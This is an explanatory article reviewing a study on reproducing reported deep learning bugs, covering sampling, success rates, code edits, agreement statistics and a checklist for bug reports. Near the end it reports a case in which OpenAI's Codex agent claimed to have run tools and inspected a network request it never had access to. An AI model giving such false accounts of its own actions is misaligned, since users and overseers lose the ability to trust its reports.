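# Shah, Rahman and Khomh on Reproducing Deep Learning Bugs

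## The study and how often reported bugs can be reproduced

A deep learning bug is a fault in software that builds, trains or runs a neural network. The fault can be in the program's code, data or settings, or in the libraries and hardware it runs on. Reproducing the bug means making the reported faulty behaviour happen again, usually on another machine and with little information beyond the bug report. Developers need to do this before they can check a fix, because if the faulty behaviour never appeared on their machine, its absence afterwards is no evidence that the fix worked.

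In *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024) tried to reproduce 165 reported deep learning bugs and succeeded with 148. They recorded which changes they had to make to the reported code and which information in the reports helped them, then tested the resulting advice with 22 developers. Mehil Shah and Masud Rahman work at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Canada, and Foutse Khomh works at Polytechnique Montréal. They released a preprint in January 2024 and published the final, larger version in the journal *Empirical Software Engineering* that November.

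Rahman and Khomh had already studied ordinary software bugs that developers could not reproduce. In *Works for Me! Cannot Reproduce*, they and Castelluccio examined 576 such reports from the Firefox browser and the Eclipse programming environment and found 11 factors behind the failures, including missing information and intermittent bugs.

### Five types of bug

Shah, Rahman and Khomh sort deep learning bugs into five types taken from an earlier taxonomy by Humbatova and others. Several of the examples below come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

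- Training bugs lie in the process by which the network learns from data. One user reported that the training loss, the number that training should push down, rose after every pass through the data.
- Model bugs lie in the structure of the network. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022), in *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems*, describe a small classifier with the wrong mathematical function in its last layer. The program ran normally, but the loss never moved and accuracy stayed near 66%.
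- Tensor and input bugs concern the shape or format of the data. (A tensor is a multi-dimensional array of numbers.) One user wanted a table of a classifier's right and wrong answers, and the program stopped with an error because the array had the wrong shape for the function that builds the table.
- API bugs are wrong uses of a library's functions, for instance a call to a function that newer versions of the library no longer support.
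- GPU bugs arise when the program uses a graphics processor, the hardware on which most large networks train. A program that runs on the main processor but crashes once it moves its work to the graphics card has a bug of this type.

### Why they are hard to re-create

A neural network usually starts from random weights, so two runs of identical code can produce different results. This matters little for a bug that crashes the program, but it makes low accuracy harder to reproduce, because one run may show the problem and the next may not.

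Bugs are also hard to reproduce without the original dataset, because a trained network's behavior depends on its training data. Reporters often describe their dataset in a single sentence or leave it out. Sometimes they can't share it because it belongs to a company or contains private records.

Library versions also change quickly. Morovati and colleagues cite a count that almost 26% of the operations in TensorFlow, one of the main frameworks for building neural networks, changed between versions 1.10 and 2.0. Shah and colleagues give an example of the trouble this can cause. A Stack Overflow user ran a built-in check in Keras, another such framework, and got "False", meaning that Keras did not recognise an object meant to feed data to the network in batches. Someone else ran the check under a pre-release of TensorFlow 2.0 and got "True". The post included no dataset, network definition,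 hyperparameters (training settings such as the batch size) or list of required libraries, so the difference had many possible explanations.

A bug that depends on a particular graphics card or driver may not appear without it. Many deep learning bugs are also silent, meaning the program finishes without an error message but gives wrong or poor results. One can check for an explicit bug by looking for its error message in the new run, but with a silent bug somebody has to judge whether the poor result on the new machine is the same one the reporter saw.

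### How the authors chose their bugs

Shah, Rahman and Khomh started with Stack Overflow posts from May 2020 to May 2023 that were tagged TensorFlow (14,971 posts), PyTorch (14,065) or Keras (3,152). Their filters left 3,412 posts, roughly one in nine. They read a sample of 75 of these by hand and found that 96% discussed deep learning bugs.

They then used the more specific tags that users had put on their posts to pick out bugs of each type. For example, they used "learning-rate" and "loss-function" to find training bugs, and "cuda" and "nvidia" to find GPU bugs. This gave 568 bugs: 193 tensor and input, 113 model, 101 GPU, 95 training, 24 API, and 42 that fell under more than one type. The method takes little work, but the labels are only as accurate as the tags. All seven tags for API bugs name kinds of error, such as "typeerror" and "importerror", which almost guarantees that the API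 group consists of explicit bugs.

The team added 100 bugs from Defects4ML, a benchmark built by Morovati, Khomh and colleagues, to these 568. They tried to reproduce 165 of the resulting 668 bugs and succeeded with 148. The work took about 280 person-hours, or some 1.7 hours per attempted bug. If one person could not reproduce a bug within 60 minutes, a second person tried. The team might have reproduced some of the other 17 with more time or a different machine.

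To be included in the study, a post had to have an accepted answer, at least one line of code and no negative score from other users. Each condition makes a bug more likely to be reproduced, which raises the expected success rate. An accepted answer means that somebody solved the problem to the asker's satisfaction, so readers can learn the probable cause. Code gives the reproducer a place to start, and the score requirement removes the worst-written questions. A keyword filter also dropped posts with the words "how", "install" or "build" in order to remove requests for instructions. It probably removed some problems with the environment too, which are among the hardest to reproduce on another machine.

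So the 90% applies to reasonably complete reports of problems that somebody had already solved. A developer working from a new report has no accepted answer to read and will probably do worse. It is hard to say how much worse, because Shah, Rahman and Khomh did not try to reproduce bugs from a sample of the posts they had filtered out.

### Where the 3% comes from

Shah and colleagues write in their introduction that only 3% of deep learning bugs are reproducible, citing Defects4ML. That figure and their own 90% measure different things, so comparing them does not show a thirtyfold improvement.

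Morovati and colleagues wanted a benchmark on which researchers could test debugging tools. They kept 62 of 1,777 bugs from GitHub, the site where developers share code, and 38 of 1,296 from Stack Overflow, or 3.3% overall. But they discarded any bug that used a version of Python older than 3.6 or a framework other than TensorFlow or Keras, was unrelated to machine learning, was not described in English, or had a report that did not list the required libraries or the data. A PyTorch bug therefore lowered the percentage even if it was easy to reproduce. They kept none of the 169 bugs in one of the older collections they screened.

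Some bugs were discarded because attempts to reproduce them failed. Morovati and colleagues mention programs that did not compile and bugs that did not appear under the reported conditions, and in a few cases they gave up after considerable time. They do not say how many of the roughly 3,000 discarded bugs failed for these reasons. They had also set a goal of 100 bugs for their first release and kept checking candidates until they reached it. The 3% is therefore largely the share of candidates that passed a screen for benchmark material, rather than the success rate of people who tried to reproduce bugs. It does show that few reports come with libraries and data attached.

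In *RepGen*, a paper on a tool that writes scripts to reproduce reported bugs, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2026) attribute the figure to "a recent study" that they say manually reproduced only about 3% of the bugs it examined. But the study they cite is their own from 2024, in which they reproduced 90%.

### From 83% to 90%

The January 2024 preprint has a lower success rate than the final article, with 85 of 102 bugs reproduced (83%). Between the two versions, attempts and successes both rose by 63, while failures stayed at 17.

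At the preprint's rate, one would expect ten or eleven failures in a fresh sample of 63 bugs, so 63 successes would be surprising. The most likely explanation is that Shah and colleagues extended their sample with exactly the 63 GitHub issues they count in Defects4ML (Morovati and colleagues themselves count 62). This is an inference from comparing the two versions, but the matching numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence.

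If bugs from Defects4ML account for the rise from 83% to 90%, the rise is weak evidence of how reproducible deep learning bugs are. Morovati and colleagues had already reproduced every bug in Defects4ML and packaged each one with its data, the exact versions of its libraries and instructions for triggering it. The 83% would then be the better estimate for reports that nobody has prepared in advance. It may still be slightly too high, because Shah, Rahman and Khomh drew the 102 bugs from the whole pool of 668, which included Defects4ML.

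### A stricter check of the benchmarks

In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024, revised October 2026), Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues examined Defects4ML and four other collections of bugs. They set aside 185 of the 490 faults as unsuitable and checked the remaining 305 against four conditions: the faulty code matched the code in the original post or commit, the fix matched the original fix, the training data were the same, and those data were realistic. Only 47 of the 305 faults, or 15.4%, met all four.

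The researchers then tried to reproduce the bugs. For bugs about the shape of tensors, they dropped the two conditions on data because the content of the data hardly matters there, which brought the number of bugs to 90. They reproduced 49 of them, or 54%. Of the 41 failures, 19 came from old versions of Python or TensorFlow that the team could not install or replace.

Jahangirova and colleagues reproduced 12 of 29 bugs from Defects4ML, far fewer than one would expect given that all of them had been reproduced before. But their test was harder than that of Shah and colleagues, who required only that the reported behaviour appear again. Jahangirova and colleagues ran each faulty and each fixed program 20 times. Where the symptom was poor performance, the worst run of the fixed program had to be at least as good as the best run of the faulty one, and the improvement had to be statistically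 significant. In nine of the 17 failures the difference was not significant, and in two more the fixed program did worse. Only six failures came from programs that would not run properly or needed a version of TensorFlow that the team could not install.

Jahangirova and colleagues removed 32 of the 100 bugs in Defects4ML before testing, and these exclusions are perhaps more worrying than the failures. In seven of them, the faulty program was the same as the fixed one or differed only in trivial ways such as variable names. Three were duplicates, and most of the others were how-to questions or faults unrelated to deep learning. If the final article's 63 extra successes do come from this benchmark, some may involve entries like these.

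One Stack Overflow question appears in both studies, which judge it by very different standards. The person who posted it wanted to classify MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits, but the posted code trains on rows of all ones and rows of all zeros. Shah and colleagues filled in the missing batch size and number of training passes, ran the code five times and saw the bug every time. Jahangirova and colleagues use the same question as their example of unrealistic training data. Both judgements seem fair based on the code, since the bug does recur, but in a program unlike anything anyone would deploy. Reproducing the bug is enough for a developer who wants to answer the question, but not for a researcher who wants to know whether a debugging tool works on real systems.

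### Rates by type

Shah and colleagues also report how often they succeeded with each type of bug and how long a successful reproduction took on average.

| Type of bug | Success rate | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 89.65% | 52.5 |
| Model | 88.46% | 43.9 |
| API | 81.81% | 45.5 |
| Tensor and input | 80.75% | 43.8 |
| GPU | 42.85% (3 of 7) | 57.33 |

These figures are identical in the preprint and the final article, although the sample grew by more than half in between, so they cannot describe the final 165 bugs. The 89.65% rate for training bugs is 26 out of 29, and 26 is the number reproduced in the preprint. Other percentages in the final article imply 48 reproduced training bugs, and 48 successes cannot give a rate of 89.65% for any whole number of attempts. The GPU figure may still hold, because Defects4ML contains no GPU bugs to add.

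Shah, Rahman and Khomh conclude that API, model and tensor bugs are easier to reproduce than training and GPU bugs. Training bugs have the highest success rate, though, so only the reproduction times support this conclusion for them. The gaps between the first four rows are small for groups of this size.

The GPU rate stands out, even though it rests on only seven attempts. Three succeeded, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 16% to 75%. Shah, Rahman and Khomh attribute the rate to a gap in our understanding of how deep learning code interacts with graphics hardware and drivers. Their test machine may be a simpler explanation. It was a Windows 11 desktop with Intel Iris Xe graphics, which is built into the main processor. They searched for GPU bugs using three tags, two of which were "nvidia" and "cuda". CUDA, the software layer through which deep learning frameworks use Nvidia's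 cards, does not run on Intel graphics. A bug that needs an Nvidia card could not have appeared on this machine however good the report was, and that alone may explain the four failures.

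## Reproducing a bug from its report, step by step

The code posted in a bug report is seldom enough to reproduce the bug. Shah and colleagues found that only 9.41% of code snippets (8 of 85) worked unchanged. They reproduced 85 bugs in the preprint, so the figure probably describes that smaller, earlier sample. For the rest, they had to change or add something before the bug would appear. They call these changes edit actions and distinguish ten kinds, which the table lists in the order they would be carried out.

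| Step | Edit action | What it does | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the code | Import addition and dependency resolution | Adds missing import statements and installs the libraries | The snippet uses functions without importing them |
| Complete the code | Compiler error resolution | Repairs syntax errors and undefined names | The code stops before it reaches the reported problem |
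| Complete the code | Obsolete parameter removal | Deletes arguments that the installed library rejects | A few arguments are all that stop the code from running |
| Complete the code | Version migration | Rewrites the code for a newer library version | The old version will not install and many calls have changed |
| Supply the data | Dataset procurement | Downloads the original dataset | The report names a public dataset |
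| Supply the data | Input data generation | Creates artificial data of the reported shape, type and range | The original data are missing or private |
| Supply the model | Neural network construction | Rebuilds the network from its description | The report describes the network but omits its code |
| Supply the model | Downloading models and tokenizers | Fetches a pre-trained network and the tool that prepares text for it | The program builds on a published model |
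| Set hyperparameters | Hyperparameter initialization | Fills in missing settings such as the batch size | The report leaves them out |
| Run | Logging | Prints intermediate values | The symptom is a value that the program does not display |

### Reading the report

The developer first notes the exact error message or specific wrong result that would show the bug has been reproduced. The report may also contain library versions, the shape of the data and a description of the network, which help in later steps.

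Shah and colleagues checked the type of each Stack Overflow bug against the description, the error trace, the expected behaviour and the accepted answer. They also dropped posts that gave no evaluation metric, such as accuracy or loss, because without one they had nothing to compare their own result with. That rule makes sense only for silent bugs, since a crash can be reproduced without an accuracy figure.

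The remaining work depends on where the report comes from. A Stack Overflow question usually has a short snippet without the surrounding program, so the developer has to guess the software versions and supply the data. A GitHub issue belongs to a repository, which often has the whole program and a list of its dependencies. The developer copies the repository and checks out the commit, or saved version of the code, that contains the bug. They then install what that version needs, including any databases or outside services, and run the part where the bug should occur. Files or private data may still be missing, and a large project takes time to understand.

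Shah and colleagues could look up the commit for each of their GitHub bugs in Defects4ML. A developer with an ordinary issue has to work out which commit to use, because someone may have fixed the bug in the current code. If the user doesn't supply a commit, the RepGen tool takes the last one before the date of the report, but Shah and colleagues warn that the reporter may have been running a different version.

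### Rebuilding the environment

Shah and colleagues used a program called pipreqs to detect which libraries a snippet needed, and installed them in a separate virtual environment for each bug. They used Python 3.10 unless the post named another version.

A mistake at this step can cause a new failure that looks like the reported bug. Shah and colleagues note in their RepGen paper that a script may crash because of an incompatible library version. They also note that a virtual environment separates Python packages but not system drivers, so it can't recreate the reporter's graphics driver.

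The environment is therefore worth checking before running anything. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, list the installed packages with the command `pip list`, or reuse the same container or virtual machine. They compare datasets by checksum, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does.

The safest choice is to install the versions the reporter used, because the code then needs fewer edits. This isn't always possible. Jahangirova and others, for example, could not install some old versions of Python and TensorFlow. Company policy or the needs of the developer's own project may also rule out old versions.

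### Completing the code

About 47% of the Stack Overflow posts lacked information about dependencies. In one of them (post 50306988), a small network learned a simple two-feature classification task extremely slowly, while logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 100% accuracy. Shah and colleagues worked out that the code needed Keras, NumPy and Python's random module. They added the imports and saw the same slow learning.

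When code and library versions don't match, removing an obsolete parameter is a smaller change than migrating the whole program, but it can still alter what the program does. Another user complained that PyTorch's tool for preparing models for phones did not reduce the size of the model file (post 65992364). The call included the argument `backend="Vulkan"`, which the installed version did not accept, so Shah, Rahman and Khomh deleted it and reported that the bug appeared. But that argument selects the graphics interface on which the model should run, so the edited program no longer specified the same optimisation as the original.

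### Supplying the data and the model

If the report names a public dataset, the developer can download it, as Shah and colleagues did with the image collection CIFAR-10 for post 73966797. Otherwise the developer has to generate data from the report's description. The reporter of post 43464835 gave the shape of the training data, (300, 5, 720), and a sample row. Shah and colleagues filled an array of that shape with values from 0 to 400 and reproduced the bug.

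The same approach works when the network is missing from the report. In post 63204176, the user was training a logistic regression model on the MNIST handwritten digits. Inside the training loop, the program overwrote the loss function with a tensor, so a later pass through the loop failed with a type error. The user posted the loop but not the model. Shah and colleagues wrote several models that fit the description, added code to load MNIST and kept the user's loop. The reconstruction is convincing because the fault is in the loop, which the user had posted.

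If a program builds on a published model, the developer downloads that model. In post 69660201, the reporter had trouble feeding text to a classifier and mentioned only a preprocessor for the language model BERT from TensorFlow Hub, a model library. The authors downloaded a BERT preprocessor and a matching encoder, which was enough to trigger the error.

### Setting the hyperparameters

Shah and colleagues had to fill in hyperparameters for 56 bugs. One came from the question with training rows of all ones and all zeros, whose author reported a test accuracy of 13.9% (post 31880720). The researchers tried batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and between 1 and 10 epochs, or passes through the training data.

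If Shah, Rahman and Khomh tried every combination, they tested 30 settings, and they do not report which of them gave the matching result. The more settings someone tries, the more likely one is to match by luck. A network trained for a single epoch may also score badly just because it has hardly begun to learn. It would be safer to choose common default values before looking at any results, and then check whether the symptom persists with other reasonable choices.

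### One success and one failure

In post 50920908, a user had trained a Keras network to sort examples into several classes and wanted a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistakes each class for another. The program converted each of the network's outputs to true if it was above 0.5 and false otherwise, then passed these values and the correct labels to `confusion_matrix`. The program stopped with the message "multilabel-indicator is not supported".

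Each label was a one-hot row, with a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. With three classes, the second is written [0, 1, 0]. The function requires a single class number per example, and it treated the rows as labels for examples that can belong to several classes at once.

Shah and colleagues reproduced the error with three edits:

1. They generated an artificial dataset with several classes, because the post did not include the training data.
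2. They imported `confusion_matrix`. TensorFlow also has a function of that name, but the file path in the user's error trace shows that this one came from scikit-learn, a general machine learning library.
3. They set the hyperparameters, using the posted code as a guide.

The new program gave the same error. Artificial data are enough here because the error depends on the format of the labels, not on what the network has learned. The artificial labels do need the right format, because plain class numbers would have made scikit-learn raise an error about mixing two formats instead. The accepted answer, which converts each row into a class number with `argmax`, also confirms the cause.

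The failed case is the Keras check that returned "False" for one user and "True" for another (post 58190114). Shah and colleagues say that edits could make the code run but that the bug is too complex to reproduce. The missing imports may better explain the failure to reproduce it. A commenter suggested that the user had mixed two copies of Keras, the standalone library and the one inside TensorFlow. Each has its own `Sequence` class, and an object from one does not pass a check for the other's. This would also explain why the check worked when the user copied its source code into the program, since the copy would have used the same `Sequence` as the rest of the code.

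The person who got "True" had imported both parts from TensorFlow. If the commenter was right, that choice removed the bug. The error trace in the confusion-matrix post shows which library to import, but the `Sequence` post has no such clue. That post dates from 2019, before the period the authors collected posts from, so it is probably an illustration rather than one of their 17 failures.

### Deciding whether the bug has appeared

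For an explicit bug, Shah and colleagues required the new run to give the same error message as the report. This is easy to check, but a general message can have many causes. When they evaluated RepGen in *Imitation Game* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2025), they used a stricter test that required the same type of error, with the same key details (such as the mismatched tensor shapes), at the same stage of the program (for example, training rather than later use). They also ran each script five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

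For a silent bug, the original test was to run the edited code five times with different seeds and average the metric. The bug counted as reproduced if the average lay "within a 5% error margin" of the reported value. The authors do not say whether they mean 5% of the value or five percentage points. For the reported accuracy of 13.9%, the difference is large:

- A relative margin is 5% of 13.9, or about 0.7, so the average must lie between 13.2% and 14.6%.
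- A margin of five percentage points allows anything from 8.9% to 18.9%, a range about seven times as wide.

In his doctoral report, *Understanding the Challenges of Reproducing Deep Learning Bugs*, Shah (2024) repeats the test without specifying whether the margin is relative or in percentage points. In *Imitation Game*, Shah and colleagues apply the same margin to loss and memory use. Percentage points make no sense for those measures, so the margin is more likely relative.

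The research they cite for the threshold suggests instead that it is in percentage points. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained a network 16 times with the same seed and got accuracies from 77.3% to 80.2%, which they call a 2.9% difference. At an accuracy of 80% the choice hardly matters, since a 5% margin runs from 76% to 84% if it is relative and from 75% to 85% if it is in percentage points. It matters much more for a network that performs very badly, as many networks with silent bugs do.

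Shah, Rahman and Khomh also cite Alahmari and others, who found that metrics could vary by 3% to 7% between models trained with the same data and code. At the upper end of that range, a faithful reproduction could fail the test.

Averaging can hide a mismatch too. Five runs with accuracies of 4%, 6%, 18%, 20% and 21.5% average 13.9%, although no run comes close to that figure. Anyone who uses this test should also report the individual results. Shah and colleagues do not give the five accuracies for the 13.9% bug.

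Chen and colleagues set a much stricter standard for reproducing a model, requiring two training runs to give identical predictions. Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee this on a graphics processor, which may add numbers in a different order each time and so round them differently. The team achieved identical predictions for seven models by replaying recorded random values and replacing the operations that varied, which made training 24% to 114% slower on the six open-source models. Someone reproducing a bug seldom has the reporter's random values, but they don't need an identical network to reproduce the fault.

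Some silent bugs have an exact symptom and need no margin. In post 70546468, a user expected a tensor of shape (2, None, 3) but got (2, None, None), where "None" marks a size the program has not fixed. Shah and colleagues added a logging statement, which printed the same wrong shape. A script can also compare the value with the expected one and stop if they differ. RepGen produced such a script for a program that was supposed to replace the placeholder value -100 before passing data to a network. The original program ran without an error, but the script stopped with one when -100 reached the network.

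### Agreement between raters

The first author and a collaborator both worked on an initial set of ten bugs and compared their results using Cohen's kappa. This statistic measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the most that this difference could be:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

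A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose two people judge ten bugs. One says yes to six, the other says yes to eight, and they agree on eight. They would be expected to agree by chance on a fraction 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 of the bugs, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.545, or 54.5%.

Shah and colleagues report 54.5% agreement on their first ten bugs. They held two meetings to resolve their disagreements and reached 89.1% on ten more. The first author then reproduced the remaining 128 while the collaborator checked the work, with an average kappa of 85.4%.

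Shah, Rahman and Khomh do not say what the two people were rating. It can't have been a single yes-or-no verdict on each bug, because one disagreement in ten would give a kappa of at most 80% and no disagreements would give 100%. They may have compared finer details, such as which edits each bug needed. The three groups add up to 148, the number of successes, so the figures seem to leave out the 17 failures. In the last stage, the collaborator reviewed finished work, which makes agreement easier than if both had started from the report.

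### When an edit changes the bug

The data that Shah and colleagues generated for post 61781193 show how easily an edit can remove a fault or replace it with another. The user's training loss stayed constant, which suggested that the network was not learning. Each input was a sequence of 80 numbers standing for words, and each label was a number from 1 to 3. Shah and colleagues generated 1,000 labels with `torch.randint(1, 3, (1000,))`, which produces only 1 and 2 because the function excludes its upper limit. Including 3 requires `torch.randint(1, 4, (1000,))`.

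The missing label could hide an error. PyTorch's standard classification loss numbers the classes from 0, so a network with three outputs accepts only the labels 0, 1 and 2. A label of 3 would stop the program, but these data don't contain one.

A more serious problem is that the inputs and labels are both random, so there is no relationship between them to learn. Even a correct program would show a nearly flat loss until it began to memorise the examples. Seeing the reported symptom is therefore weak evidence that the reported fault caused it.

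Resolving a compiler error carries a similar risk. In post 71514447, the training loss rose after every epoch, and the user suspected the program was calculating it wrongly. The code did not run because it never defined the loss function, so Shah and colleagues filled in cross-entropy, a common choice. This was harmless if the fault was in how the training loop added up the losses, but if the fault was in the missing function, they had replaced the faulty code.

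Version migration changes the most code. Post 45711636 concerned an image network written for TensorFlow 1.3.0 that failed because one of its dimensions became negative. Shah, Rahman and Khomh rewrote it for version 2.14.0 and got a matching error message. A layer in such a network slides a small window across the image. If the window has width k and moves one step at a time, without padding, an input of width n gives an output of width n − k + 1, so an input of width 1 and a window of width 3 give −1. Padding the edges to preserve the width removes the error.

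During the migration, Shah, Rahman and Khomh changed how the code specified padding and pooling windows, and removed input shapes they considered obsolete. These settings help determine whether a dimension becomes negative, so a mistake in translating them could have removed the error or produced the same message for a new reason. Migration can also repair an API bug by accident. If the bug is a call to a function that the library has dropped, updating the call fixes it.

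Because they might introduce new bugs themselves, Shah and colleagues worked in isolated virtual environments, ran the edited code five times, and checked the results by hand for anything odd. They also used random data and settings and built several networks, so that a result would not depend on one arbitrary choice. These precautions help against chance results and library conflicts, but less against a wrong edit, which will usually give the same wrong result all five times.

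A better check is to apply the known fix to the edited program and see whether the symptom goes away. Shah and colleagues could have done this for the Stack Overflow posts they collected, all of which had accepted answers, but they do not report doing so. For the GitHub bugs, they ran the tests that came with Defects4ML. For post 61781193, the symptom would probably have remained after the fix, because even a corrected network would have had nothing to learn from the random data.

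## What each type of bug needs, and which records to keep

While reproducing the bugs, Shah and colleagues noted which parts of each report helped them and sorted these parts into five kinds of component information. Each percentage below is the share of reproduced bugs whose reports contained that kind.

- Logs (87.6%) include error traces, compiler messages and the loss or accuracy that a program prints as it trains. One user posted a training log (post 34311586), and Shah and colleagues saw the same odd behaviour in their own run.
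- Code (82.1%) ranges from a few lines to a whole program. A user working with the language model T5 posted everything from data preparation to evaluation (post 76186890), and the code needed no significant changes.
- Data (77.4%) means the dataset itself or a description of its shape, types, ranges and distribution.
- Model (58.1%) covers the number of layers, their properties and how they connect.
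- Hyperparameters (47.9%) here include the loss function. One user had written a loss function containing the constants 2 and 0.5 (post 65993928). The bug lay in how the program calculated the loss, so a reader would have had little chance of reproducing it without those numbers.

The figure for code looks low, since the study included only Stack Overflow posts with at least one line of code. Shah and colleagues presumably counted only code that helped reproduce the bug.

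### Support and confidence

Shah, Rahman and Khomh linked information and edits to types of bug using Apriori, an algorithm that finds items that often occur together, such as products in a shopping basket. They turned each reproduced bug into a "transaction", a short list of items. For example, a training bug whose report described the data and the hyperparameters became {training, data, hyperparameters}.

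Apriori first counts single items and drops the rare ones. It joins the remaining items into pairs, drops the rare pairs, and repeats the process with larger sets. This saves work because a set can't occur more often than any of its members, so the algorithm never has to count a set that contains a rare item.

Two measures describe the result:

support(X) = transactions containing X / all transactions

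confidence(X ⇒ Y) = support(X and Y together) / support(X)

The published percentages imply 29 reproduced tensor bugs, 16 of which needed hyperparameter initialization. Out of 148 transactions, the support is 29/148 = 0.196 for tensor bugs and 16/148 = 0.108 for tensor bugs with that edit. The confidence of the rule that tensor bugs need this edit is 0.108 / 0.196, which equals 16/29, or 0.55, because the total cancels out.

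When a rule links one bug type to one edit, its confidence is the percentage of bugs of that type that were reproduced using that edit, and this percentage can be calculated without Apriori. Apriori also finds larger combinations (the team extracted 284 rules for edits and 34 for information), but the advice is based on the simple pairs.

| Type of bug | Information most often present | Edits most often needed |
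|---|---|---|
| Training | Code 0.86, data 0.82, logs 0.76 | Input data generation 0.56, import addition 0.46, compiler error resolution 0.38, dataset procurement 0.35, hyperparameter initialization 0.33 |
| Model | Logs 0.79, code 0.71, model 0.64 | Hyperparameter initialization 0.51, dataset procurement 0.44, compiler error resolution 0.41, import addition 0.41, network construction 0.37 |
| Tensor | Data 0.97, logs 0.93, code 0.72 | Hyperparameter initialization 0.55, input data generation 0.52, import addition 0.52, dataset procurement 0.41, obsolete parameter removal 0.34 |
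| API | Logs 0.85, code 0.75, model 0.70 | Input data generation 0.40, hyperparameter initialization 0.40, import addition 0.35, logging 0.25, obsolete parameter removal 0.25 |

The table has no row for GPU bugs, and the team had reproduced only three of them in the preprint. For model bugs, the article's text gives model information a confidence of 78.57%, but its table gives 64.29%. The table lists 78.57% for logs, so the number in the text is probably a mistake.

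### How far to trust the table

The order within a row often depends on a difference of only one or two bugs. For API bugs, the first edit occurred in 8 of 20 cases and the third in 7. The last two each occurred in 5, and their confidence of 0.25 is below the 30% minimum that Shah and colleagues set.

A larger problem is that they mined only the bugs they had reproduced. The table therefore describes what successful attempts had in common, and the 17 failures may have shared the same features. Suppose that 130 of the 148 reproduced bugs came with logs. If 15 of the 17 failures did too, the success rate would be 90% with or without logs, so logs would make no difference. If only 5 of the failures had logs, the success rate would be 96% with logs and 60% without them. The table is compatible with both cases.

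The edits are easier to interpret, because a developer can see from them what work to expect. They also show what reporters leave out. Hyperparameters are missing from every list of the top three kinds of information, yet filling them in is among the top five edits for all four types of bug. Adding imports is also among the top five for all four, although library versions are not one of the five kinds of information. A reporter who supplied only the top three items for their type of bug would leave out the settings and versions that the next person most often has to guess.

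The advice also depends on where the bugs come from. In the preprint, network construction was the most common edit for model bugs, with a confidence of 0.75. In the final article it is fifth, at 0.37. The preprint's percentages fit a group of 20 model bugs and the final article's fit a group of 41, which would mean that 15 bugs needed network construction in both versions. If that is right, none of the 21 added model bugs needed its network rebuilt. This would make sense if the added bugs were GitHub issues from Defects4ML, since a repository usually contains the network's code. In that case, rebuilding the network is good advice for someone working from a Stack Overflow snippet but mostly irrelevant to someone who has the full project.

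Shah and colleagues also divide some types into subtypes, which gives more specific advice. Logging is not among the top five edits for training bugs in general, but they used it for 58% of bugs in the loss function, where a developer needs to see intermediate values. They rebuilt the network for 79% of model bugs that concern individual layers and 71% of those that concern the overall structure. These last two figures seem inconsistent with the table, because they imply at least 21 rebuilt networks and the table lists only 15 for all model bugs, unless some bugs belong to both groups.

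### A checklist for reports

The checklist below combines the five kinds of information with the gaps that Shah and colleagues most often had to fill.

- Symptom: the complete error message and trace, or for a silent bug the metric, its value in each run and the value the reporter expected.
- Code: a program that runs by itself, imports included, or the exact commit if the code is in a repository.
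- Environment: versions of Python and the libraries, plus the graphics card and driver if the program uses one.
- Data: the name of a public dataset, or else the shape, type, range and class balance of a private one, and any preprocessing.
- Model: the code for the network, or its layers in order with their sizes and activation functions.
- Hyperparameters: every setting, including defaults, constants in custom functions and the random seed.
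- Logs: the output from the start of the run, since the cause may come well before the error.

A few made-up rows of data may be enough for a tensor bug, but for a training bug the reporter may also have to describe how the inputs relate to the labels, which is much harder. Library versions are especially important when reporting an API bug.

Before posting, the reporter can run the example in a fresh environment to quickly find missing imports and files. Someone judging a report can check whether a stranger could start the program without first asking a question. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest using their findings to detect missing information and write follow-up questions.

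Shah, Rahman and Khomh also propose changes to Stack Overflow and GitHub. Stack Overflow would add a format for deep learning bugs, with fields for dataset details, framework versions, hardware and runnable code. It would focus on common bugs with quick solutions, while GitHub would handle bugs that need deeper investigation. They ask GitHub projects to keep their repositories complete, current and well documented. Both sites would reward people who report and solve bugs, for instance with badges, and Stack Overflow could open "Deep Learning Debug Rooms" where users work on a problem together in real time.

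The reporting format is based on the information the team had to reconstruct. The badges and debug rooms are plausible ideas, but the team did not test whether they would produce better reports.

### From debugging to accountability

Shah, Rahman and Khomh argue that reproducing bugs matters for safety as well as for checking fixes, because unfixed bugs can do serious harm. Their example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They don't discuss who has to explain a failure and answer for it.

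The connection is an inference, but a fairly direct one. If nobody outside a company can re-create a failure, outsiders have to rely on the company's word about what caused it, whose component was at fault and whether the repair worked. Investigators can sometimes use a good log to establish what a system did without running it again. Re-creating a failure also doesn't settle who should have prevented it.

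Rahman and Khomh address this subject more directly in later work on AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and uses tools to carry it out. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) examined 385 faults from 40 projects. They suggest that weak error handling and limited logging hide the causes of many faults and make simple mistakes hard to diagnose. They used Apriori again, this time noting that its rules do not establish causality. They also filtered out issues that nobody could reproduce, treating them as noise, so their sample probably underrepresents the faults with the worst records.

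Bugs in agents are also harder to reproduce than bugs in most programs because the same input can produce different outputs (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026, *When Agents Fail*). *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 255 bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular response and the surrounding code, called the harness, handles it badly. In 108 of them, the agent gave no sign of a problem.

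In one such case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex claimed to have started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. The log was enough to show that the claim was false without making the model repeat it.

To reproduce such bugs, the researchers recommend collecting the model's output, the arguments it passed to tools, its context (the text it was working from) and the log of tool calls. A developer can then feed the recorded output back into the harness instead of waiting for the model to produce it again. This is a good way to test the harness, but developers can't use it to find out how often the model would produce that output or whether a newer model still does.

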